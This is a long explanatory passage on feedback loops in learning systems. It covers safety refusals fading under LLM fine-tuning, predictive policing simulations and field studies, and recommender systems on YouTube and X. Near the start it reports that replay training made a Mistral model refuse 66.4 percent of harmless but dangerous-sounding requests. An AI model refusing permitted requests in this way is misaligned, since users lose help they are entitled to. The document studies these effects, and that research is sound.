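| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

Models that had learned specific responses ended up safer in every case than models that had learned stock refusals, but mostly because they had started out safer. Only Llama clearly lost less safety with specific responses than with stock refusals, and Qwen lost slightly more. Models also learned a stock refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, which suggests that the refusal was hardly connected to the content of the request.

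### What decides whether caution lasts

Replay, which means mixing old examples into new training data, can prevent much of this forgetting. In one comparison from *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a Mistral model's accuracy on an old task fell from 100 to 5.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 97.8 percent with replay. The model also learned the new task slightly better with replay. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes having the current model answer old prompts again and training it on its good answers, but notes that replaying the original examples is already a strong defence against forgetting.

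Replay can also make a model more cautious than it was before. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 stored examples into the data for each task, 350 of them refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones. Averaged over three task orders, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests fell to 1.0 percent, but its refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous rose from 13.0 to 66.4 percent. Training it to match the original model's outputs on the same examples kept both rates much closer to their starting values, with compliance at 46.7 percent and refusals at 18.1 percent.

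If a developer deletes old verdicts, the model's later estimates depend on how it generalizes from the rest. Suppose the calendar assistant combines the verdicts on a particular change with the manager's overall acceptance rate of 80 percent, which it counts as six extra verdicts. After four rejections in January, it estimates a 48 percent chance (4.8/10) that she will accept moving the Monday meeting. If it proposes only changes with an estimated chance above 50 percent, it will not propose the move while those rejections remain in its data. If the developer deletes verdicts after 60 days, the estimate rises above 50 percent in March and the assistant proposes the move again. This will annoy the manager if her colleague is still in training, but she will welcome it if the training has ended early.

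If the assistant had counted the overall rate as eight verdicts, its estimate after the four rejections would have been 6.4/12, or 53 percent, and it would have stopped proposing the move only after a fifth rejection. A neural network has no explicit formula, so it is harder to predict what it will do once the rejections are gone. In Adventure Seeker, the network extrapolated from what it had learned on safe ground in exactly the wrong direction.

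This kind of forgetting also requires the parameters to keep changing. An assistant whose developer stopped training it at the end of January would keep its 48 percent estimate even if someone deleted all the records. Joshi and colleagues found that smaller updates can slow the forgetting. An agent with fixed parameters that relies on written notes, like the one that prohibited whole classes of gem fusion, will follow its rule as long as the rule stays in the notes.

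## Feedback loops in predictive policing

A police force's records depend partly on where its officers go. Officers find drug offences on the streets they patrol and miss those elsewhere, so software that plans patrols from past records may keep sending them to the same streets. In the hot stove effect, a learner has too little data about the options it avoids. Predictive policing software also accumulates records from the streets it favours, and each new record makes it more likely to send officers back. Simulations show how such a loop can arise, but the few field studies have found more mixed results.

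### Forecasts of people and places

Person-based systems try to predict who will be involved in crime. Chicago's police had a "heat list" of about 400 people. In 2013 a commander visited one of them, a 22-year-old with no violent record, to warn him not to commit further crimes, as Lum and Isaac recount in *To predict and serve?* (2016). Most research on feedback concerns place-based systems, which predict where crimes will happen.

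PredPol, an American company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold one of the best-known place-based systems. It divided a city into boxes 500 feet on each side. In its published method, the forecast rate of crime in a box is

background rate + sum over past incidents of θω × e^(−ωs),

where s is the time since an incident, θ sets how many further crimes an incident tends to trigger, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. The idea comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded incident raises the forecast for its box for a while. In the large American jurisdiction that Jabri studied in *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), officers received a map of the 24 highest-ranked boxes in each district for every shift and patrolled them between calls.

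The risk of a loop depends on how incidents get into the records. Officers discover some incidents on patrol, while residents report others, such as burglaries, regardless of where officers are. Victims and witnesses account for around 80 percent of the crimes reported to police and officers on the scene for about 6 percent, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). The balance is different for offences such as drug possession, which often have no victim to call the police.

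### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug offences in Oakland, California. To estimate where people used drugs, they combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as the areas outside them.

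Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. The algorithm reproduced a bias already in the records, but this result doesn't show a feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the data.

To study feedback, they ran the simulation again and increased the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent officers. The extra crimes went into the data for later forecasts. The gap between the higher forecasts for places the algorithm had already targeted and the forecasts for other places became wider than in the original run. However, the 20 percent was an assumption, not a measurement of what extra patrols find.

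According to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), PredPol objected that its forecasts didn't use drug offences or arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland records also included incidents that had not led to an arrest. She added that if officers find additional crime in targeted places, even initially representative data will become unrepresentative. Her argument defends the feedback mechanism but doesn't establish how strong it is for crimes like burglary, which officers seldom discover themselves.

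### An urn with two districts

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer and two districts. An urn contains red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each day works as follows:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the district of that colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.

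The share of red balls is both the system's current estimate of the red district's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes there next.

Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, and the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to either. The urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones. If 1,000 visits follow the same 60–40 split, the officer finds about 60 crimes in the red district and 40 in the black one. The urn then has about 120 red balls and 80 black ones, still a 60–40 split. The new data seem to confirm the starting estimate, although the correct split is 50–50.

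Chance also affects the split, especially early on, when each new ball changes it more. In the long run, the share of red balls settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the share will probably end within a few points of 62 percent. The outcome is therefore largely luck when there are few early records, and it stays closer to the starting split as their number grows.

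Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 11 percent of visits to the red district and 10 percent of visits to the black one. Patrols in proportion to crime would send the officer to the red district 11/21 of the time, or 52.4 percent. But if the urn is half red, 52.4 percent of new balls are red on average, which raises the urn's red share. At 60 percent red, 62.3 percent of new balls are red. On average, the red share of new balls is always higher than the urn's, so the urn's share keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it reaches 100 percent in the limit.

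The red share can take a very long time to approach its limit. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and the officer makes one visit a day, the difference in crime rates alone would take about 37 years to raise the red share to 60 percent. Chance in the early visits could move the share that far much sooner, in either direction.

The loop ran faster in a version based on Oakland. The district with the most recorded drug incidents started with 609 balls and the next with 379. Their estimated drug use was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the top district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols. Each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's use of recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model converged on sending 100 percent of patrols to the top district.

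Ensign and colleagues also paired the top district with a randomly chosen one that had only seven recorded incidents but an estimated rate of 2.36 a day. The top district's correct share was 61 percent, but the model again converged on giving it 100 percent.

### How residents' reports soften the loop

Reported incidents keep arriving from a district even when the officer is elsewhere, which limits how far the estimates can drift. Let x be the top district's share of balls, and let w be the weight the system gives to discovered incidents, leaving 1 − w for reported ones. If officers and residents both record crime at the true rates, the average daily additions are

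top district: 3.69 × (wx + 1 − w)

second district: 2.82 × (w(1 − x) + 1 − w).

The system settles when the top district's share of the new balls equals its share of the urn. With equal weights, this condition becomes 0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0, so x is about 0.599. The same calculation for other weights gives:

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols to the top district |
|---|---|
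| 0% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 100% |

Residents' reports keep the feedback loop from running away completely. Some error remains as long as discovered incidents have any weight, because extra patrols in the top district still produce extra records. This error may be small for crimes that residents usually report but large for drug possession.

When a system suppresses a proposal, it usually receives nothing equivalent to a resident's report. The calendar assistant would learn that Monday mornings were free again only if the manager told it without being asked.

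### Correcting for patrol frequency

The urn model goes wrong because it counts discovered incidents without adjusting for how often the officer visits each district. Let p be the share of patrols that go to the red district, and let a and b be the crime rates in the red and black districts. On average, the system records pa discoveries a day in the red district and (1 − p)b in the black one. The ratio of these counts depends on p as well as on the crime rates.

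Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to patrol frequency. The system keeps a discovery in the red district with probability 1 − p and one in the black district with probability p. The average numbers kept are then

red: p × a × (1 − p)

black: (1 − p) × b × p.

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so their ratio is a to b, the true ratio of the crime rates.

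Suppose the officer makes 900 visits to the red district and 100 to the black one, and finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to each. That produces 90 discoveries in the red district and 10 in the black one. The system discards 90 percent of the red ones and 10 percent of the black ones, leaving nine of each. Weighting each discovery in inverse proportion to patrol frequency would have the same effect on average without discarding any. Reported incidents don't need this correction because they don't depend on patrols.

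With the correction, the Oakland urns converged on the true shares. Ensign and colleagues then tried the correction on PredPol's algorithm, changing only the incidents it received. In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones were still noisy but fluctuated around the true ratio.

The correction works only if officers sometimes visit both districts. If p is 1, the factor p(1 − p) is zero and the correction discards every discovery. In the simulation, the officer's destination was random, with probabilities that followed the forecasts. A force that patrols only the highest-ranked boxes does not make random visits to the others. The correction also assumes that officers discover the same proportion of crimes in each district, which may not be true if they search people more readily in one of them.

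### When some districts report less crime

A police force could avoid the patrol loop by training only on residents' reports, but the forecasts would then depend on who calls the police. Akpinar and colleagues tested this with simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using survey data for the city's 19 urban districts. Between 13 and 33 percent of victims reported the crime, depending on the district. The researchers generated about six years of crime, removed the unreported incidents and fitted a model much like PredPol's to the rest. Every day for about six months, the model marked the 50 one-kilometre-square cells with the highest forecasts as hot spots.

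The district of Usaquén had the largest share of residents who were victims of crime but the lowest reporting rate. It received 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported the crime, received 126.1 percent. On average, a cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the correct number, but often put them in the wrong cells. The survey gave only one reporting rate per district, so the division could not correct for differences in reporting between cells in the same district.

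The simulated patrols had no effect on crime or reporting, so the error in Bogotá came from the original data, not from a feedback loop. But a loop could arise through reporting. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research finding that people are more willing to report crimes when they see the police as just and legitimate. If aggressive patrols damage that trust, residents may report less, and the district's forecasts may fall while crime continues. This loop would send officers away from the district instead of back to it.

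Unequal reporting doesn't always favour the same groups. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which 44 percent of assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim were reported, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other pairings. Police records alone can't show how much crime they miss. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas, but cautions that an unusual pattern isn't an estimate of unreported crime.

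### A less regular loop in Baltimore

The urn model has two districts with constant crime rates. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, using crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of hot spot policing, an older approach that sends officers to areas with a high density of past crime. One version used a month of data and the other a year or more.

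The simulation covered 300 days. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers together had a 75 percent chance. In half of the eight settings, residents also reported 40 percent of crimes. The settings also differed in the number of officers and in whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

During the simulation, patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month hot spot method and in three with the longer-term one. So the feedback loop doesn't require sophisticated software, and it may persist in a city that replaces predictive policing with hot spot maps. PredPol was the most accurate method on average in seven settings and usually had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods, though its faster drift could reverse that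 advantage over a longer period.

Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only data on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used data on all crimes. The drift wasn't constant, because changes in where crime occurred sometimes drew officers away from areas they had been concentrating on.

These results depend on treating the recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. If past policing had already distorted the records, the simulation's baseline for true crime would be distorted too. The simulated patrols also never prevented a crime, although police forces use such systems mainly to prevent crime.

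### What field studies measured

The strongest experimental evidence on arrests comes from a trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department from November 2011 to January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed the results in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst. The source was chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which it was.

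The racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in both kinds of box in two divisions, and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third (8.5 percent versus 14.9 percent).

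The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had biases of their own, so it can't show that either kind of map led to fair arrests. It also wasn't designed to detect a feedback loop. The maps alternated daily, so anything patrols added to the records under one kind of map could affect later maps of both kinds. The forecasts used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which are mostly reported by victims. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the results might be worse for a system trained on arrests or on offences that leave officers more discretion. The doubling of arrests in the algorithm's boxes suggests why, since a system trained on arrests would have received many more records from the places it flagged.

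The Markup audited the accuracy of crime predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions from 2018 matched the type, place and shift of a crime that was later reported. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city of 54,000 people, so most were bound to fail. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that the software correctly predicted 34 of the 336 relevant crimes, or 10 percent.

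Police in Plainfield bought a forecasting system but barely used it. Officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. The software therefore had almost no opportunity to influence its own data, so there was no feedback loop to measure. Plainfield is not evidence of what happens when a department follows the forecasts.

Jabri came closer to measuring one part of the feedback loop. In November 2019, PredPol added two types of burglary to the crimes it used for daytime forecasts in the jurisdiction she studied. Officers then received a new set of boxes, but the software kept calculating the old set in the background. This let her compare boxes that officers received with similar ones they would have received under the old formula.

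When officers received a box, serious property and violent crime in it fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, or roughly 30 percent. Calls about gunshots about doubled, rising by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes. Reported traffic incidents also seemed to rise, but the evidence was weaker. The obvious explanation is that patrols deter burglars and robbers but also stop more drivers. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went, so these estimates measure the effect of showing officers a box, whether or not they patrolled it.

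Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. Forecasts of burglary can be self-negating, because patrols reduce the burglaries that would have confirmed them, while forecasts of offences that officers discover can be self-fulfilling. The system she studied had both effects, since its inputs included gunshot calls as well as robberies and car thefts. Her study measured the effect of boxes on crime records but didn't follow many rounds of retraining, so it doesn't show whether patrols concentrated in fewer places over time.

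Some deployments may produce very few discoveries. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones. Officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot spot patrols. If the patrols produced few other records, a model trained on the results would have had little new data to amplify.

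### Systems and laws in 2025 and 2026

PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, no longer operates under either name. The Markup reported in 2023 that the company would close at the end of that year and that its customers were moving to a patrol platform run by SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but said it hadn't bought the source code for predicting crime. It had bought HunchLab, another place-based system, in 2018. Police therefore continued to use software to direct patrols after PredPol closed. In July 2026, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* still counted predictive policing among the most debated strategies in its series.

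Person-based prediction also continues in the United States. According to a 404 Media investigation that Techdirt's *predictive policing* page quoted in September 2026, Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. Searches can produce data only about drivers the police stop, so training a model on that data would create a selective-labels problem like the bank's.

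Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime are exempt. Because the prohibition concerns assessments of individuals, it doesn't cover systems that only rank places by predicted crime, the kind in which researchers have mainly studied feedback loops.

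## Feedback loops in recommender systems

A recommender system picks a few videos, products or posts from a very large collection and learns from what people click on. Most of its data comes from items it chose to show, much as a police force discovers drug offences only where it patrols. A recommender may also change what people like, which makes its feedback loop harder to study. These loops are often strong in simulations. In experiments with real users, recommendations strongly affect what people click on, but the measured effects on what they think are mostly small.

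### Clicks on items the system chose to show

Suppose a video site has three new cooking videos that people would like equally. It puts video A first on the page, where it gets 100 clicks, and video B tenth, where it gets 16. It never shows video C. If the site ranks videos by clicks, A will stay at the top and C will never appear. This distortion is called exposure bias because clicks depend on what the site showed as well as on what people wanted.

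The site can correct for position if it knows how much position matters. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) assume that an item's chance of attracting a click is proportional to n^(−0.8), where n is its place in the list. This roughly matches observed behaviour. An item in tenth place then gets about 16 percent of the clicks it would get in first place, and dividing B's 16 clicks by 0.16 gives 100, the same as A. The correction works like weighting police discoveries by patrol frequency, and it also fails when there is nothing to weight, as with video C, which has no clicks.

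Exposure bias also makes it hard to tell how much activity a recommender causes. Measured by simple counts of clicks on recommendations, recommenders account for roughly 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity, according to *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015). But a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

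A user may click on more cooking videos over time because she always liked cooking and the site has started showing her more of them, or because watching them has made her like cooking more. The site could tell which by occasionally showing her a random selection of videos. If her tastes are fixed, she will click on the same proportion of randomly chosen cooking videos as she did at the start.

### Retraining when tastes stay the same

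Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users chose based on how much they expected to like an item and its place in the list. With the position effect described above, a user would pick the tenth item over the first only if the tenth appealed to them more than six times as much.

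The study compared four common kinds of recommender, which relied on an item's overall popularity, its content, the choices of a user's friends, or patterns in all users' past choices (matrix factorization). The benchmarks were a random recommender and an ideal one that ranked items by each user's true preferences. In one version, the researchers trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, and ran it for another 50. In the other, they trained it after ten steps and then retrained it at every step through step 100.

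The researchers measured the similarity of two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If each user chose 50 items and 20 of these were the same, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers compared each result with the same pair's result under the ideal recommender.

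After a single round of training, similar users became slightly more alike than they would have under an ideal recommender, but after a while they returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, all four recommenders made similar users more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap kept growing. Even users paired at random became too alike, most of all when the recommender relied on popularity.

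The extra similarity did not bring users items they liked more. The users who lost the most compared with the ideal recommender were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's. One likely reason is that a simple model describes unusual tastes poorly and steers people with those tastes towards what others choose.

In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for exposure made users less alike and gave them items they liked more. A developer might not notice that this correction is needed, because tests on clicks collected under one recommender tend to favour similar recommenders. Many researchers test new methods on ratings from MovieLens, a site that already recommends films based on patterns in its users' ratings.

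### When recommendations change tastes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. The user clicks with probability σ(μ), where σ is the function that turned scores into probabilities in the two-point lending example. A click raises μ by an amount δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. The average change per showing is therefore

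δ × (2σ(μ) − 1).

If δ is positive, interest tends to move away from zero. At μ = 1, the user clicks 73 percent of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.46δ per showing. At μ = −1, it falls at the same rate.

The paper proves two general results about an item that the system never stops showing:

- Interest will eventually pass any limit, in one direction or the other, if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below.
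- Interest will move off towards plus or minus infinity for good if, in addition, the size of each change is limited and the average push outwards stays above some minimum at extreme levels.

These conditions concern the user's reactions, and the recommender controls only how often the item appears. Suppose each showing multiplies the user's interest, μ, by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to about 117 after 50 showings. If k is −0.1, as it might be for someone who gets bored, it shrinks to about 0.005. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues acknowledge that the real dynamics are usually unknown and that interest can't be observed directly, so their results show only what could happen.

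Their simulation had 100 items and ran for 5,000 steps, with five items shown at each step. The value of δ varied between items from −0.01 to 0.01. For items with a negative δ, a click reduced interest, which tends to pull it back towards zero. The study compared five recommenders, listed here from the fastest change in interests to the slowest:

1. One that showed the items with the largest δ.
2. One that knew the user's current interests exactly and showed the five favourites.
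3. Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item, given the clicks so far, and shows the items with the highest draws.
4. An upper confidence bound method, which adds a bonus for rarely shown items, much like the lending rule that gave unfamiliar applicants the benefit of the doubt.
5. One that chose items at random.

With every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call echo chambers an apt metaphor for performatively stable models, because the data such a model produces give no reason to change it.

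The effect of exploration depended on how much the researchers added. A little random noise in the recommender that had access to the user's interests made those interests change faster, because the system found items with a larger δ and kept showing them. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the change. Exploration helps correct a biased sample when tastes are fixed, but it can also change tastes when showing an item affects how much people like it.

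Adding new items worked better. With a fixed collection, the system must keep showing at least one item indefinitely, but if enough new items arrive, it can limit how often each one appears. Growing the collection from 100 to 600 items over 10,000 steps stopped or nearly stopped the drift for the random and upper confidence bound methods. Thompson sampling needed growth to about 50,000 items. No growth rate in the study was enough for the two recommenders that knew the user's interests or the values of δ.

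### Why sampling can limit amplification

Most recommenders show the items with the highest scores. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain how always choosing the top option can amplify a bias. They study a simpler loop, in which a model's outputs go directly into its training data. For example, some people tag their photos by hand, others let a model do it, and developers later retrain the model on all the tagged photos they find online.

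Suppose two-thirds of the health workers in a set of photos are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most probable tag will label them all "nurse" and be right 67 percent of the time. A model that samples, giving the tag "nurse" with a probability of two-thirds, will be right only 56 percent of the time, but it will preserve the original proportions.

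Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the proportions in the model's output stay close to those in its training data, whatever those are. Let g be the largest gap between the two. Each round adds m photos tagged by people and k tagged by the model. If b is the original share of nurses and s is their share in the training data after many rounds, s can settle no higher than the solution of

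s = [mb + k(s + g)] / (m + k).

This gives s = b + (k/m)g. The model's output can exceed s by another g, so it can exceed the original share by at most

g × (m + k)/m.

If people tag a fifth of the new photos, a gap of 1 percentage point can grow to at most 5 points, no matter how many rounds of retraining follow. If people tag half, the limit is 2 points, and if they tag none, there is no limit. In the nurse example, a model that always chooses the top tag starts with a gap of 33 points, so the formula gives no useful guarantee.

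The researchers tested this in three settings. In the results below, the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels or text.

| Task | Measure | Rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in a photo | Share labelled "dog" (50% in original data) | 90 | Up 0.8 points |
| Describing people in photos of mostly female activities | Share labelled female (about 70% in original data) | 16 | 90% to 97% |
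| Completing text by sampling | Quotation marks per completion | 13 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Completing text by searching for the most probable wording | Quotation marks per completion | 13 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The quotation marks were a sign of repetitive text, and under the search method they increased beyond even the researchers' estimate of the theoretical limit. The dog classifier barely changed, although it always chose its top label. Classifiers that fit their training data very closely can reproduce its proportions without sampling. When Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted the text model, the search method ended with only 0.8 quotation marks per completion, but the model became much worse at predicting new text. Always choosing the top option therefore removes the guarantee but does not necessarily cause runaway amplification.

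The theorem doesn't apply directly to recommenders, because the clicks come from users and the theorem assumes the model has no influence on which cases arise. But recommenders can have a similar problem. If a user spends 70 percent of her time on dramas and 30 percent on comedies, a system that ranks films purely by how likely she is to watch them may show her only dramas. Taori and Hashimoto cite earlier work on recommenders that show each kind of item in proportion to the user's interests.

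### Measuring how far a platform can steer people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of a platform's influence over its users. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that the platform could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = maximum over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) describes what user u does now, z_f(u) describes what the same user would do if the platform took action f, and dist is the distance between them. Suppose the behaviour is daily viewing of one type of video, and the most influential action available would add 10 minutes for half the users and remove 20 minutes for the rest. Then P is 15 minutes. Increases and decreases don't cancel out, because both are signs of influence.

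A platform with little performative power can do no better than learn from the data it has, while one with a lot can also gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. A platform's performative power therefore limits how much an optimal model can improve on ordinary retraining. In the paper's theoretical model, competition between two companies with interchangeable services can reduce performative power to zero.

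Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of influence for search engines. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and the researchers collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its clicks by 42 percent, and moving it down two places by more than 50 percent. Combining a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes reduced its clicks by 66 percent.

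If the first result normally received 40 percent of all clicks, a 42 percent loss would be about 17 percentage points, so performative power over clicks on that result would be at least 0.17. It could be higher because Google could make other changes that the study didn't test. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest that investigators could use such figures in competition cases. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

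The experiment measured only immediate clicks. Someone who clicks on whatever appears first hasn't necessarily changed their mind about what they want.

### Evidence from YouTube and X

Critics have argued that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme political videos. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with bots that copied real people's viewing. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. The first bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. The second always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage.

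The researchers did this for 125 viewing histories, most of them from people who watched far-right videos. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who watched centrist videos and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right ones.

In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right ones. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 moderate videos. The recommender could adjust because the bots watched videos from another person's history, whether or not YouTube recommended them.

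These results apply to desktop viewing on YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Because bots have no tastes, the study can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the viewing habits that the study treats as people's own preferences.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants used a site resembling YouTube and started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. Two of the four took the same side as the last video in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. Participants could watch up to five videos and spent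 an average of 23 minutes on the site. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos, which either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

The slanted version led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. But it had little effect on viewers' opinions, which the researchers measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions in the first three experiments came from one study of the minimum wage, in which conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video became more conservative by 0.05. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to about one person in six moving one step on every five-point question.

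The first three experiments could reliably detect average shifts of about 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. They would probably have missed a shift of 0.005 per session, which could still matter if it accumulated to 0.2 over forty sessions. If each effect faded within days, the total would stay close to zero. An average shift of 0.005 could also mean that one person in a hundred shifted by 0.5 while the rest didn't change. Liu and colleagues say their results don't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, susceptible groups.

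A longer experiment on the social network X found clearer changes in opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts users followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The final sample had 4,965 people. The table shows the effect of switching feeds compared with staying on the original one.

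| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

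All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved opinions slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither change had a significant effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

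Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following these accounts after returning to the chronological feed, so turning off the algorithm didn't remove its influence. This may explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election detected no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. This lasting influence also conflicts with the usual assumption that the same model produces the same data, since what people see in a chronological feed depends on which algorithm they used before.

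Switching the algorithmic feed on may have had a different effect from switching it off partly because the two groups contained different kinds of users. About three-quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently. The experiment also captured only part of the feedback loop. It showed that a feed can change which accounts people follow, but not how those accounts affected later recommendations or whether opinions would have kept shifting after seven weeks.

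## An AI proposer that learns from its own rejections

On X, the algorithmic feed kept influencing what people saw after they had switched it off. Similarly, when an AI proposer learns from a reviewer's rejections, they can keep affecting its proposals after the reasons for them no longer apply. A small model shows how, using illustrative calculations rather than measurements of any product. All counts are averages.

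### Learning what to withhold

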